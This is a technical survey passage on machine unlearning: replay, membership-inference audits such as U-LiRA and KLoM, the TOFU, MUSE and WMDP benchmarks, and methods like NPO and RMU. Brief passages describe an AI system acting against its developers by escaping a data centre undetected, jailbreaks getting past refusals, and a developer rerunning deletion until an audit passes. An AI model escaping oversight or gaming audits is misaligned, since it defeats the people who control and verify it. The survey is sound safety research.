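Abdullah X's method keeps a single model and records its training in enough detail to run it again. The target must be more specific than "train without the forget set", because deleting examples and packing the rest into new batches changes what the batches contain, may change the number of training steps, and produces a different model. Trace-preserving replay keeps the original batches but replaces each deleted example with a dummy that has zero weight in the loss. The order of the data, the random seeds and the size of each training step stay the same.

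For this to work, the original training run must meet three conditions. The training loss must be a sum over examples rather than an average, because removing an example from an average would change how much every other example counts. The developer must fix the software and hardware settings so that identical inputs always produce identical numbers. The developer must also have saved a copy of the model and the training algorithm's internal state from before the model first trained on any of the deleted data.

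Abdullah X tested replay on language models with 160 million, about 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Before each replay, the deleted examples were physically absent from the data store. The replayed model matched a separate reference run bit for bit every time, including all 2,775,208,960 stored values of the largest model. The two runs shared most of their code, so a mistake in that code could have affected both equally.

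For the largest model, the log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one saved copy of the model and its training state. A developer who wants to start a replay from late in training needs many such copies, and Abdullah X does not report their total size. The log also lists the identifiers of deleted examples, which could be a problem if an identifier reveals whose data it was.

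Replay has to start before the earliest deleted example, so it saves time only when all the deleted examples came late in training. To delete *m* examples at random positions in a single pass through the data, the developer has to repeat about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run, even with ideally placed saved copies. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. Deleting a random 5% of the data from the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The guarantee also covers only the logged run. All three experiments started from published pretrained models, and replay did not remove what those models had learned in pretraining.

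The billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 questions and answers from TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors, and Abdullah X then removed 400 of them. The model scored almost the same on those 400 questions before and after the deletion, on a measure of how strongly it prefers true answers to false ones. The similar scores don't indicate a failed deletion, because replay had removed the examples' influence exactly, as defined by the recorded run. The model may have learned little from them in the first place, since training used a very low learning rate. Abdullah X did not measure the model's answers before that training, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

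## Testing whether influence has been removed

A test of influence removal has to compare the changed model with models that never trained on the forget set. For small image classifiers, researchers can train hundreds of models to make this comparison directly. These comparisons showed that fast deletion methods left traces that weaker tests had missed. Doing the same for a large language model would take too much compute, so researchers mostly test methods on knowledge they have just added by fine-tuning. A good score on these tests is weak evidence that a method would remove the influence of text from pretraining.

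### The right score is not zero

A model can correctly classify examples it was never trained on, so it is a mistake to test for influence by counting how many forget-set examples the model still gets right and treating a lower count as better. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, or 500 images, and retrained a ResNet-18 classifier on the rest. The retrained models misclassified 5.85% of the removed images on average. They got about 471 right without having seen them, roughly as many as they would with any 500 new images.

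An unchanged model therefore also scores well. It fits its training images almost perfectly, so it gets nearly all 500 right, and its accuracy is only about six percentage points above the target. A method that made the classifier get every removed image wrong would be 94 points below the target.

Fan and colleagues compared nine deletion methods with retraining on four measures: error on the forget set, accuracy on the retained images, accuracy on test images, and the share of the forget set that a membership attack classed as never used in training. When they removed a random 10% of the images and retrained, the attack classed only 12.86% of the removed images as unused, although the retrained models had seen none of them. A deletion method's share therefore means little until it is compared with the share for a retrained model.

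The table shows each method's average distance from retraining, in percentage points, when the forget set is 10% of the training data.

| Method | Random forget set | Selected forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 |
| Saliency Unlearning | 1.89 | 24.51 |
| Random labelling | 4.38 | 24.88 |
| Boundary shrinking | 6.84 | 37.22 |

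CF-k fine-tunes only the layers nearest the output, using the retain set. Afterwards the classifier still got 99.98% of the randomly chosen forget set right, so CF-k does almost nothing. Even so, it beat SCRUB and boundary shrinking on random forget sets. SCRUB's error on the forget set averaged 12.42%, but it varied greatly from one random forget set to the next, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 points.

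The last column uses forget sets that Fan and colleagues chose to be as hard as possible. Their algorithm trains a classifier while raising its loss on a candidate forget set, then shifts the set towards images whose loss stays low. It repeats this for about 20 rounds. Models retrained without the chosen images classified every one of them correctly, even when those images made up a fifth of the training data. For a classifier of hair colour in celebrity photographs, the algorithm mostly picked blonde women, a group that is easy to learn in that dataset because blonde hair and female faces usually occur together.

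Fan and colleagues call these the worst-case forget sets because the images' influence is difficult to remove. When the aim is to remove influence, the opposite reading is more natural. If a model retrained without the images still predicts all of them correctly, their influence on those predictions is close to zero, even as a group, and a deletion method should do very little. This explains why CF-k came within 0.08 points of retraining. Saliency Unlearning, random labelling and boundary shrinking changed the classifier far too much because they all teach it wrong labels for the forget set. The membership attack classed none of the selected images as unused for retrained models but 96.43% of them after Saliency Unlearning, a result that would look like almost perfect deletion without the comparison to retraining.

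The forget set thus determines what a score can show. If the model has barely memorized the images, a test can expose a method that does too much, but it can't distinguish a good method from doing nothing. The photograph of a cat labelled "chair" is more informative because its self-influence is 0.94, so doing nothing misses the target by 94 points.

Accuracy also doesn't capture differences in confidence. A model might label a photograph correctly with 99.9% confidence before deletion, while a model retrained without the photograph might do so with 80% confidence. Both answers count as correct, but an attacker could use the difference to infer that the photograph had been in the training data.

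### U-LiRA

Retrained models can give different confidences for the same photograph because training is partly random, so a test needs many models to establish the range of values that retraining would produce. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) do this in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* with U-LiRA, an attack they adapted from an existing membership inference attack.

A membership inference attack can test whether deletion has worked. A developer trains a model and runs a deletion method on it. The attacker then receives the model and one example, and guesses whether the example came from the forget set or was never used in training. Both are equally likely, so if deletion has worked perfectly, no attacker can expect to guess correctly more than 50% of the time.

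Earlier attacks of this kind mostly used one rule for all examples, such as a cutoff on the loss. But an odd photograph may have a high loss even when the model has trained on it, and a typical one may have a low loss even when it hasn't. U-LiRA works out a separate rule for each example:

1. Train a model on a dataset that includes the example, then run the deletion method to remove it.
2. Train another model on the same dataset without the example.
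3. Record the probability *p* that each model gives to the right label, and convert it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This spreads out values near 0 and 1, so that 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9.
4. Repeat these steps with many datasets, and fit one normal distribution to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the retrained models.
5. Calculate the same value, *o*, for the model under attack, and compare how well the two distributions fit it:

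$$p_{\text{deleted}} = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_U,\sigma_U^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_R,\sigma_R^2)}$$

Here μ<sub>*U*</sub> and σ<sub>*U*</sub> are the mean and standard deviation for unlearned models, and μ<sub>*R*</sub> and σ<sub>*R*</sub> are those for retrained models. If the result is above one half, the attacker guesses that the developer deleted the example.

Suppose the unlearned models average 3 on some photograph, the retrained models average 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model under attack gives 2.8, the formula puts the probability of deletion at about 77%. The cutoff is 2.5, one standard deviation from each mean, so over many such models the attacker's guesses would be right about 84% of the time.

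Training a new set of models for every image would take far too long, so Hayes and colleagues reused the same models across images. They trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, so each image was in the training data of about 128 models and absent from the rest. From each model's training data they drew 40 forget sets of 200 images, all from one class. They ran each deletion method on every forget set, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these to estimate the distributions and the other half as targets.

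Before deletion, U-LiRA and the best older attack were both more than 78% accurate. After SCRUB, or after a method that pushes many weights to zero, the older attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which makes the deletion look almost completely successful. But U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times the older attack's. The two attacks ranked the deletion methods in a similar order, so a weaker attack may be enough to choose between methods, but not to determine whether any of them protects privacy.

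The averages also did not show that some individual images became easier to identify after unlearning. Every method had this effect on some of the deleted images, and several had it on retained images too. The worst for retained images combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, which increased the exposure of nearly 70% of them. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes the model overfit to the retained images.

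### KLoM

Georgiev and colleagues show that a useless model can pass U-LiRA. Suppose a deletion method replaces the classifier with one whose margin (how far the score for the right label exceeds the scores for the others) is always 7, whatever the picture. The attacker learns that unlearned models always give 7, so it guesses that every image it sees was deleted. It is right about every deleted image and wrong about every image the model never trained on, so its overall accuracy is 50%, which is a perfect score for unlearning on U-LiRA. A classifier that answers at random also passes, because it too treats deleted and unseen images alike.

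This can happen with real methods as well. Georgiev and colleagues brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50% with gradient ascent by raising the learning rate until the model's accuracy on held-out images had dropped by 20%. Hayes and colleagues treat the model's general accuracy as a separate requirement, so they would not call such a result a success. But anyone who uses U-LiRA then has to weigh its accuracy against the model's.

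Georgiev and colleagues propose a measure called KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins, which compares the unlearned models with retrained ones directly:

1. Train 100 models from scratch without the forget set.
2. Train 100 models on all the data and run the deletion method on each of them.
3. Choose an image and record its margin in all 200 models.
4. Sort each group's margins into a histogram with 20 bins.
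5. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the histograms:

$$\text{KLoM}(x) = \sum_{b} P_b \log\frac{P_b}{Q_b}$$

*P<sub>b</sub>* is the share of retrained models whose margin falls in bin *b*, and *Q<sub>b</sub>* is the same share for unlearned models. The score is zero if the two histograms are identical. When only one group has margins in a bin, the calculation gives the other group a share of 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12.

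For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence has a simple form. With the means of 2 and 3 and the standard deviation of 0.5 from the earlier example, treated now as margins, it is

$$\frac{(\mu_R-\mu_U)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{(2-3)^2}{2\times 0.25} = 2$$

A divergence of 2 means that a margin from a retrained model is typically about *e*², or 7.4, times as likely under the retrained distribution as under the unlearned one. If both groups had a standard deviation of 1, the same gap between their means would give a divergence of only 0.5, because they would overlap much more. A method can also fail even when its average is right. If the unlearned margins averaged exactly 2 but had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the divergence would be about 0.8.

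A histogram of 100 margins only approximates these values, and the score depends on the bin width. For instance, the score would be zero if a single bin held all the margins from both groups. However, unlike U-LiRA, KLoM doesn't assume that the margins follow a normal distribution. Georgiev and colleagues found that assumption reasonable but imperfect in U-LiRA.

The useless classifier fails KLoM. All its margins are 7, so unless the retrained models also cluster there, the two histograms barely overlap and the score is close to its maximum. Georgiev and colleagues calculate KLoM separately for removed, retained and held-out images, and report the average and 95th percentile for each group. A method that fails badly on one image in ten will therefore have a bad 95th-percentile score, even if it does well on the rest. Datamodel Matching's KLoM scores came close to those of retraining.

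| | U-LiRA | KLoM |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 50% of guesses correct | 0 |
| Models trained | 256, shared by all forget sets | 200 for the first forget set, 100 more for each further one |
| Deletion runs for each method | 10,240 | 100 per forget set |
| Result for a constant classifier | 50%, a perfect score | Close to 12, a clear failure |

KLoM needs fewer deletion runs, but it doesn't always take less computation overall. The 100 models trained on all the data can be reused for every forget set, but each forget set needs its own 100 retrained models. Testing the nine CIFAR-10 forget sets that Georgiev and colleagues used would take 1,000 training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so retraining 100 such models for a single forget set would cost $49 billion.

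### Knowledge added by fine-tuning

For language models, researchers usually avoid repeating the pretraining by testing the removal of something the model learned during fine-tuning. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on a small dataset and another copy on the same dataset without the forget set. The second copy serves as the retrained reference.

Hayes and colleagues used this approach to run U-LiRA on PaLM 2 S, one of Google's language models. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses and 300 of their own. A third of these additions were random strings, a third revealed invented private details such as a person's salary, and a third gave false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard. They trained 20 models with the additions and 20 without, then tried to delete one type of addition at a time.

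U-LiRA still guessed correctly at least 80% of the time on the private details and the false answers, however long the deletion ran. But on random strings, the attack did worst after two passes of the deletion method, and by the tenth pass it was as accurate as before deletion, because the model now gave the strings such low probabilities that they stood out. Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping each string from the deletion process once its probability had fallen to the average for models that had never seen it. The probabilities of many strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a low probability, and U-LiRA still guessed correctly more than 75% of the time.

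The experiment shows that these methods can fail even when the forget set is small and the tester knows exactly what it contains. Its implications for pretraining data are less clear, because the models were trained on the added examples for 15 passes, until they could reproduce every response. A passage that appears once among trillions of words may leave a much weaker trace, mixed with what the model learned from similar text.

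Georgiev and colleagues point out that the reference can be any useful model that the forget set didn't affect, even if it didn't come from the original training procedure. In principle, it could be a smaller language model trained without the forget set, or a copy of the large model saved before training reached the forget set. In the bridge example, a small model trained without page 417 could show that the other 999 pages are enough to teach the opening year. But small models generally memorize less and make more mistakes, so matching one exactly would make the large model worse. It would be better to train two small models, one with page 417 and one without, and look at the difference between them. Even that difference may not carry over to the large model, since Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential passages changed a great deal with model size. An earlier copy of the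 large model is the right size, but it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. If page 417 came up halfway through training, a comparison with that copy would mix the effect of one page with the effect of half the training data.

### What TOFU and MUSE compare

Two widely used benchmarks for language models have fine-tuned references of this kind. In TOFU, researchers try to remove some of the fictitious authors from the fine-tuned model and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. The comparison relies on a truth ratio for each question:

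$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased right answer})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

The exponents keep long answers from scoring low just because they are longer. If a model gives the wrong answers an average score of 0.2 after this adjustment and the right answer 0.8, the ratio is 0.25. A model that never learned the right answer should score it more like the wrong ones, so its ratio should be closer to 1.

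TOFU then uses a standard statistical test to compare the distributions of truth ratios in the unlearned model and the reference model. The forget quality is the logarithm of the test's *p*-value. Zero is the best possible score, and large negative numbers mean that the two distributions clearly differ. The target is therefore the reference model's behaviour, as influence removal requires. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers use TOFU's questions without the reference model and check only that the model no longer gives the expected answers. Used this way, TOFU tests whether the model withholds those answers.

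A good forget quality can also result from testing too few questions. Removing 1% of TOFU involves only 40 questions, so the two cumulative distributions can be up to about 30 percentage points apart before the test finds a difference at the usual 5% level. With 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, report the best combination so far of forget quality and general ability on TOFU, using a single change to the model's parameters. Their update resembles the influence function but replaces the Hessian with a matrix that measures how much each change in the parameters would alter the model's outputs on retained text. They derive the update both as an approximation to retraining and as a way to suppress unwanted outputs while changing as little else as possible. The derivation from retraining has the same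 limits as the influence function, so the evidence that their method imitates retraining comes from its forget quality on TOFU and is only as reliable as that measure.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found that forget quality depends heavily on how the tester words the right answer. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, then applied gradient ascent to 1% of the dataset. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But when asked about one deleted author's parents, the model repeated the original answer word for word, saying that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. TOFU's formula uses a paraphrase of the right answer, while the deletion method had worked on the original wording. When Cho and colleagues used the original wording in the formula instead, forget quality fell to −31.05.

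The improvement to a forget quality of −5.03 is misleading, but the score is still a failure, because it corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.00001. The same paper reports a more worrying result. A method called inverted hinge loss achieved a nearly perfect forget quality when removing 10% of TOFU, and the model kept its other abilities. But when asked about the profession of a deleted author's father, the model repeated the word "the" over and over.

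MUSE, the other benchmark, has six criteria, which don't all use the same standard. For privacy leakage, it runs a membership inference attack on both the unlearned model and a retrained one, and compares how likely the attack is to rank a text from the forget set above a text that was never in the training data. If this chance is 50% for the retrained model, an unlearned model at 70% would still show signs of the deleted text. One at 20% would have made the text unnaturally improbable, which also reveals the deletion. Using the retrained model as the reference also accounts for cases where its result isn't 50%, which could happen if the forget set and the unseen texts differed in age or subject.

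Yoon and colleagues point out that MUSE's criteria for memorized wording and memorized knowledge don't compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the removed data. The criteria measure how much the model's output overlaps with the original text or the correct answer, and lower scores count as better. A retrained model would often score above zero, because it can guess or infer part of an answer from other data. A model that refused every question would therefore score better than a retrained one.

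### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Cho and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on any chosen answer. They call it FADE, for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence. It takes 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retrained one, and calculates how probable each answer is under both models:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_R}\!\left[\log\frac{p_R(x)}{p_U(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_U}\!\left[\log\frac{p_U(x)}{p_R(x)}\right]$$

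The first term uses answers from the retrained model, *p<sub>R</sub>*, and is large if the unlearned model would hardly ever give them. The second uses answers from the unlearned model, *p<sub>U</sub>*, and is large if the retrained model would hardly ever give them. Each term is a KL divergence, which is 2 for the two normal distributions in the KLoM example, so their FADE would be 2 + 2 = 4.

Two models retrained with different seeds also differ slightly, so Cho and colleagues used the FADE between them as the realistic target. None of the five deletion methods they tried on TOFU reached it. As gradient ascent continued, the model moved further from the retrained one than it had been before deletion began.

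The answers to a question about the profession of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father show what went wrong. Three retrained models had never learned his profession, but they agreed fairly well on what it might be. The table gives the negative log probability of three of their guesses, so lower numbers mean likelier answers.

| Answer | Retrained models | Preference methods (NPO, DPO) | Gradient ascent |
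|---|---|---|---|
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9, 0.9, 1.7 | 29.9, 20.6 | 2,112 |
| A professional videographer | 1.2, 2.8, 6.4 | 25.1, 14.4 | 1,856 |
| An accountant | 4.1, 4.2, 6.8 | 25.2, 13.8 | 1,608 |

A value of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 41%, and 20.6 to roughly one in a billion. The unlearned models had lost the ability to make an ordinary guess. The model trained with gradient ascent produced the word "narratives" repeatedly. A model trained with one of the preference methods sometimes produced a statement that its understanding didn't cover the subject, which the retrained model would almost never have done. A developer might want exactly this kind of refusal, but outsiders can infer from it that somebody has tried to remove something.

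Cho and colleagues found much the same with image generators. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures in 50 artistic styles and then tried to remove Van Gogh's. A classifier no longer recognized his style in 98% of one method's pictures and 100% of another's. Their FADE scores, estimated indirectly for images, were 327.8 and 209.4, compared with 108.2 before any deletion and only 1.92 between two retrained models. When asked for a Van Gogh, the retrained models consistently produced pictures in a different, recognizable style, while the unlearned models produced pictures with no particular style. The retrained models had also started from Stable Diffusion, whose pretraining images probably included some of Van Gogh's paintings, so they show what happens without the fine-tuning pictures, not what a model never trained on his work would produce.

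FADE is better at showing that a method has failed than at ranking the methods that fail, because very large values can dominate its average. Negative log probabilities of 30 and 2,000 both mean that a model will practically never give the answer, yet the second adds far more to the score. FADE also covers only the questions included in the test, and it needs a retrained model for comparison, so it doesn't solve the lack of such models for pretraining data.

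### Near-copies in the retained data

In the bridge example, a tester who asks for the opening year before and after page 417 is deleted will get the right answer both times and may conclude that the deletion failed. But a model retrained without page 417 would also give the right answer, so it would fail the same test.

Xu and colleagues use before-and-after tests of this kind. For images, they compare reconstructions, and for language models, they measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. They prefer these tests to membership inference, which gives a single result for a whole example, because they want to detect parts of an example that survive. They also ask the language models questions that resemble the deleted ones but were never in the training data, and the models still answer many of them well.

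These tests measure what the model still knows, which matters for full removal. To test influence removal with them, one would also have to run them on a model retrained with the same near-copies still in place and check whether the two models' results differ.

Near-copies can cause errors in membership attacks too. If a newspaper article appears on a hundred websites and the developer deletes one copy, the model will still give the article's wording a high probability, and an attacker may conclude that the deleted copy was in the training data. Near-copies cause a further problem for U-LiRA, which trains its models on random halves of the data. If a photograph has one near-copy, about half of the models will have been trained on that copy. The values for the photograph could then form two clusters, which a single normal distribution fits badly. KLoM avoids this by using the same retain set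 for all its retrained models.

The reference model is retrained without the examples in the forget set. If that set contains only one of the article's 100 copies, the reference will still learn from the other 99, so comparing the unlearned model's scores with the reference's can't show whether those copies should have been in the forget set too.

### Membership inference on pretraining data

A failed membership attack is evidence of deletion only if the attack worked beforehand. Suppose an attack on a language model's pretraining text is right 51% of the time before deletion and 50% afterwards, which is no better than guessing. The attack could hardly tell which texts were in the training data even before deletion, so it would have given about the same result if the developer had done nothing.

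This problem is likely with pretraining data. McKinney and colleagues write that one generally can't determine whether a model trained on a particular input. The classifiers that Hayes and colleagues attacked had trained on only 25,000 images, more than 80 times each, and even when nothing had been deleted, an attack was still wrong about one time in five. A language model may be trained on a given page only once, along with many others that share its facts and phrases. The strongest attacks also need many models trained with and without the text, which is too expensive for language models.

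A tester can at least report how well the attack, when run on the original model, distinguishes texts known to be in the training data from comparable texts known to be absent. If it does little better than guessing, the test can't show whether deletion worked. The text may still have influenced the model, and a better attack might find a trace that this one misses.

### Whether the weights can prove deletion

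A regulator who suspects that a developer skipped a deletion might ask to inspect the finished model, but the weights may not be enough to tell whether the deletion happened. In the example of the mean, a developer who trains on 1, 2, 3 and 10 gets a parameter of 4, and so does one who trains on 3 and 5. Someone who sees only the 4 can't tell whether the 10 was in the training data. Large networks have far more parameters and may contain much more evidence, but a developer still can't prove a deletion just by showing that another dataset could have produced the same weights.

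Randomness also makes it hard to tell from a single model whether influence has been removed. If retrained models have an average margin of 2 on some photograph and unlearned models have an average of 3, with the same spread, a model with a margin of 2.5 is equally likely to belong to either group. Hayes and colleagues deleted the same image from 100 models that differed only in the order of their training batches. U-LiRA usually detected the deletion with high confidence, but it classified ten of the models as never trained on the image. A developer could therefore run a poor deletion method several times and submit the version that passed.

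As Georgiev and colleagues summarize it, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that training is random, so one can judge approximate unlearning only for an algorithm, not for an individual model. The (ε, δ) definition already applies to algorithms, because it compares how often two of them produce models of a given kind. U-LiRA and KLoM also test algorithms, which is why they need so many models.

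An auditor would therefore have to check what the developer did as well as the resulting model. The recorded replay that Abdullah X tested makes this possible in principle. An auditor with the log, the starting copy of the model and the retained data could repeat the replay and check whether every stored value matched. This would take as much computing as the original replay, and the auditor would also have to confirm that the retained data contained no copies of the deleted examples.

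Such an audit would establish less for fine-tuning methods. An auditor could repeat a run of gradient ascent and confirm that the developer had carried out the steps it described. This would not show whether those steps produce a model close to one retrained without the data, and for pretraining data nobody has the retrained models needed to check.

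## Why researchers often choose full removal

Researchers can test full removal without retrained models, because a model that has lost a fact should do no better than guessing when asked about it. They don't need the original training data either, since other text on the same subject can serve as the forget set. This makes full removal convenient to study, but a better reason to choose it is that some knowledge, such as how to build a weapon, is dangerous regardless of which document the model learned it from. However, researchers who choose full removal can't claim to have deleted particular data, and they have to decide for themselves exactly which knowledge to remove.

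### A pass mark without retraining

The most popular benchmark for removing knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so a model that knows nothing about the subject should get about 25% right. Li and colleagues' removal method reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small language model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, fairly close to the 25% target. This test requires no retraining, whereas KLoM needs 100 retrained models for every forget set.

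If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

On this assumption, Zephyr knew about 52% of the answers before the removal and 8% afterwards.

A model that doesn't know an answer may still be able to rule out some of the wrong ones. If general biology lets it rule out one wrong answer out of four on every question, guessing among the other three gives a score of about 33%. A model retrained without any dangerous material might score that well, and lowering the score to 25%, the level of random guessing, would mean removing ordinary biology too. That level is a reliable pass mark only for facts that nobody could infer, such as a date chosen at random. This is why Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess.

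A score can also be too low. A model that gets only 5% of the questions right must still hold information about the answers it avoids, as does the model that always answers 1949. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), like Li and colleagues, marks lower WMDP scores as better, which makes sense only for scores above 25%, the level expected from guessing. Even a score at that level doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model may keep it and decline to answer.

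### Forget sets from outside the training data

A forget set for influence removal has to be part of the training data. If someone supplies a page the model never saw, leaving it out of training changes nothing, so the right response is to keep the model as it is. For full removal, the same page may still be useful as a sample of the subject to be removed.

Most researchers work on large models that somebody else trained. *TOFU* (2024) says it is arduous to work out what is in a training corpus of trillions of words and word fragments. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest broadening their own definition of full removal to allow for text from outside the training data. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes the forget set behind the Zephyr result as an independent collection of scientific passages from the web.

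The method still has to generalise from this sample to everything else the model knows about the subject. Triantafillou and colleagues list several open questions, including how large the sample must be compared with the full set of relevant examples, and when it would be better to spend money on finding more examples than to rely on the method to generalise.

### Knowledge that is dangerous from any source

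Suppose the 1,000 pages in the bridge example were instead papers describing the same step in making a virus spread more easily. Perfectly removing one paper's influence would leave the model just as dangerous. The model could even pass a membership inference test, because an attacker might be unable to tell that the paper had been in the training data. Deeb and Roger therefore reject membership inference as "not the relevant metric for the purpose of preventing LLM misuse". Triantafillou and colleagues agree, and add that an attacker might still be able to show that other papers on the subject had been in the training data.

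Researchers argue for removing such knowledge because the alternatives have weaknesses. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people can get around the refusals with specially designed prompts, known as jailbreaks. Developers can also filter dangerous text out of the training data, but a customer who is allowed to fine-tune the model may put the knowledge back. Li and colleagues suggest that a company should remove the knowledge after any such fine-tuning and before it makes the model available, so that anyone who gets past the refusals finds nothing dangerous to extract.

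In his 2024 post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger applies the same reasoning to AI systems that might act against their developers. He would remove virology, for instance, and most facts about the company that runs the system and the people in charge of it. A system that didn't know which software vulnerabilities were real would also find it harder to break out of a data centre without getting caught.

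Roger also points out that removal can't stop people from misusing knowledge that the model is allowed to keep. For example, a model that helps students with cybersecurity exercises can help a criminal with the same techniques. Removal also can't stop a model from rediscovering the missing information or reading it in a prompt, and Roger expects rediscovery to become easier as models improve. The argument for removal to prevent misuse is therefore strongest for facts that are hard to rediscover and have few harmless uses.

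### Invented facts

Researchers who want a retrained reference as well as a known pass mark can invent the facts. In TOFU, GPT-4 made up 200 authors from attributes such as birthplace and gender, and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that these invented authors don't appear in the pretraining data of the model being tested, so it learns about them only when researchers fine-tune it on the 4,000 question-answer pairs. The researchers then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

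The two aims therefore coincide when the forget set contains all 20 question-answer pairs about an author. If a tester removed only ten of them, the other ten might reveal some of the missing answers, and the aims would differ. The retrained reference model needs only another round of fine-tuning, on 3,600 pairs if 20 authors are removed.

Deeb and Roger's Random Birthdays dataset pairs randomly generated names with random years of birth, which a model also learns by fine-tuning. The names give no clue to the years, whereas a TOFU author's name may hint at a birthplace. Knowing some of the birthdays doesn't help a model guess the others either, and Deeb and Roger tested this. This makes the dataset suitable for testing the absolute version of full removal.

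These designs have drawbacks. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, followed the fine-tuning procedures for TOFU and for MUSE's news dataset and found that both made the model substantially worse on IFEval, a test of how well it follows instructions. Because this damage occurred before any removal, it makes the harm done by the removal itself harder to measure. Fan and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for using WMDP instead, the other being their interest in "model capability unlearning" rather than the removal of memorized examples. Facts learned in brief fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on invented facts can be too optimistic.

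### What the methods optimise

Most full-removal methods fine-tune the model to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget part is meant to remove the target, and the retain part is meant to preserve everything else. The number α sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in how they define the forget part.

**Gradient difference** uses the ordinary training loss for both parts but reverses the sign of the first:

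$$-L(\text{forget set}) + \alpha L(\text{retain set})$$

Minimising this loss makes the forget set less probable and the retain set more probable. With α at zero, the method is plain gradient ascent. It can overshoot in the same way because the reversed term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a forbidden answer from 50% to 25% reduces that term by 0.69, and so does cutting it from one in a billion to one in two billion.

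**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** adapts a technique for training models on people's preferences, and treats each forget example as an answer that people dislike. Let *r* be the probability of that answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. The formula that Fan and colleagues give for the forget part simplifies to

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

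where the developer chooses β. This can't fall below zero, and its effect fades as the answer becomes less likely. At the start, when *r* is 1, it pushes the probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. With β at 1, the push falls to 18% of that strength when the answer is ten times less likely than it was, and to 2% when it is a hundred times less likely.

NPO is less likely than gradient ascent to ruin the model, but it still uses no information about how a model without the knowledge would behave. Because it measures *r* relative to the original model, it can push the probability of the right answer well below what a model without the knowledge would assign by guessing, as Cho and colleagues found on TOFU.

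Gradient ascent and NPO also work on particular wordings. Making a model less likely to write that a bridge "opened in 1931" makes other text more likely, which could include the statement that the first cars crossed it in 1931. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models stopped producing the forbidden text but still produced paraphrases with the same content. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the aim, and they note that nobody has settled which aim NPO is supposed to serve.

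**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, the method that Li and colleagues applied to Zephyr, doesn't change the probabilities of particular answers directly. It changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as it processes a text. Let *M*(*t*) be the activations at one chosen layer for *t*, a word or word fragment, and let *M*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) be the original model's activations at the same point. The two parts of the loss are

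$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{average of } \lVert M(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 \text{ over the forget set}$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \text{average of } \lVert M(t) - M_0(t)\rVert^2 \text{ over the retain set}$$

Here *u* is a random direction that stays the same throughout training, and the number *c* sets how far to push in that direction.

Suppose the layer produced only two numbers, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 20, so that *cu* = (12, 16). If the original activations for a word in a virology paper were (3, −1), the forget loss for that word would start at 9² + 17² = 370. Training would reduce it by moving the activations towards (12, 16), whatever the word meant. For a word in the retain set, the loss would start at zero, and any change to the activations would increase it. After training, the later layers receive large, meaningless activations whenever the text is about virology, and Li and colleagues'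 experiments suggest that this makes the text hard for those layers to process.

To save memory, they update only the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers don't change, so any knowledge stored there is still in the model, even if ordinary questions no longer bring it out.

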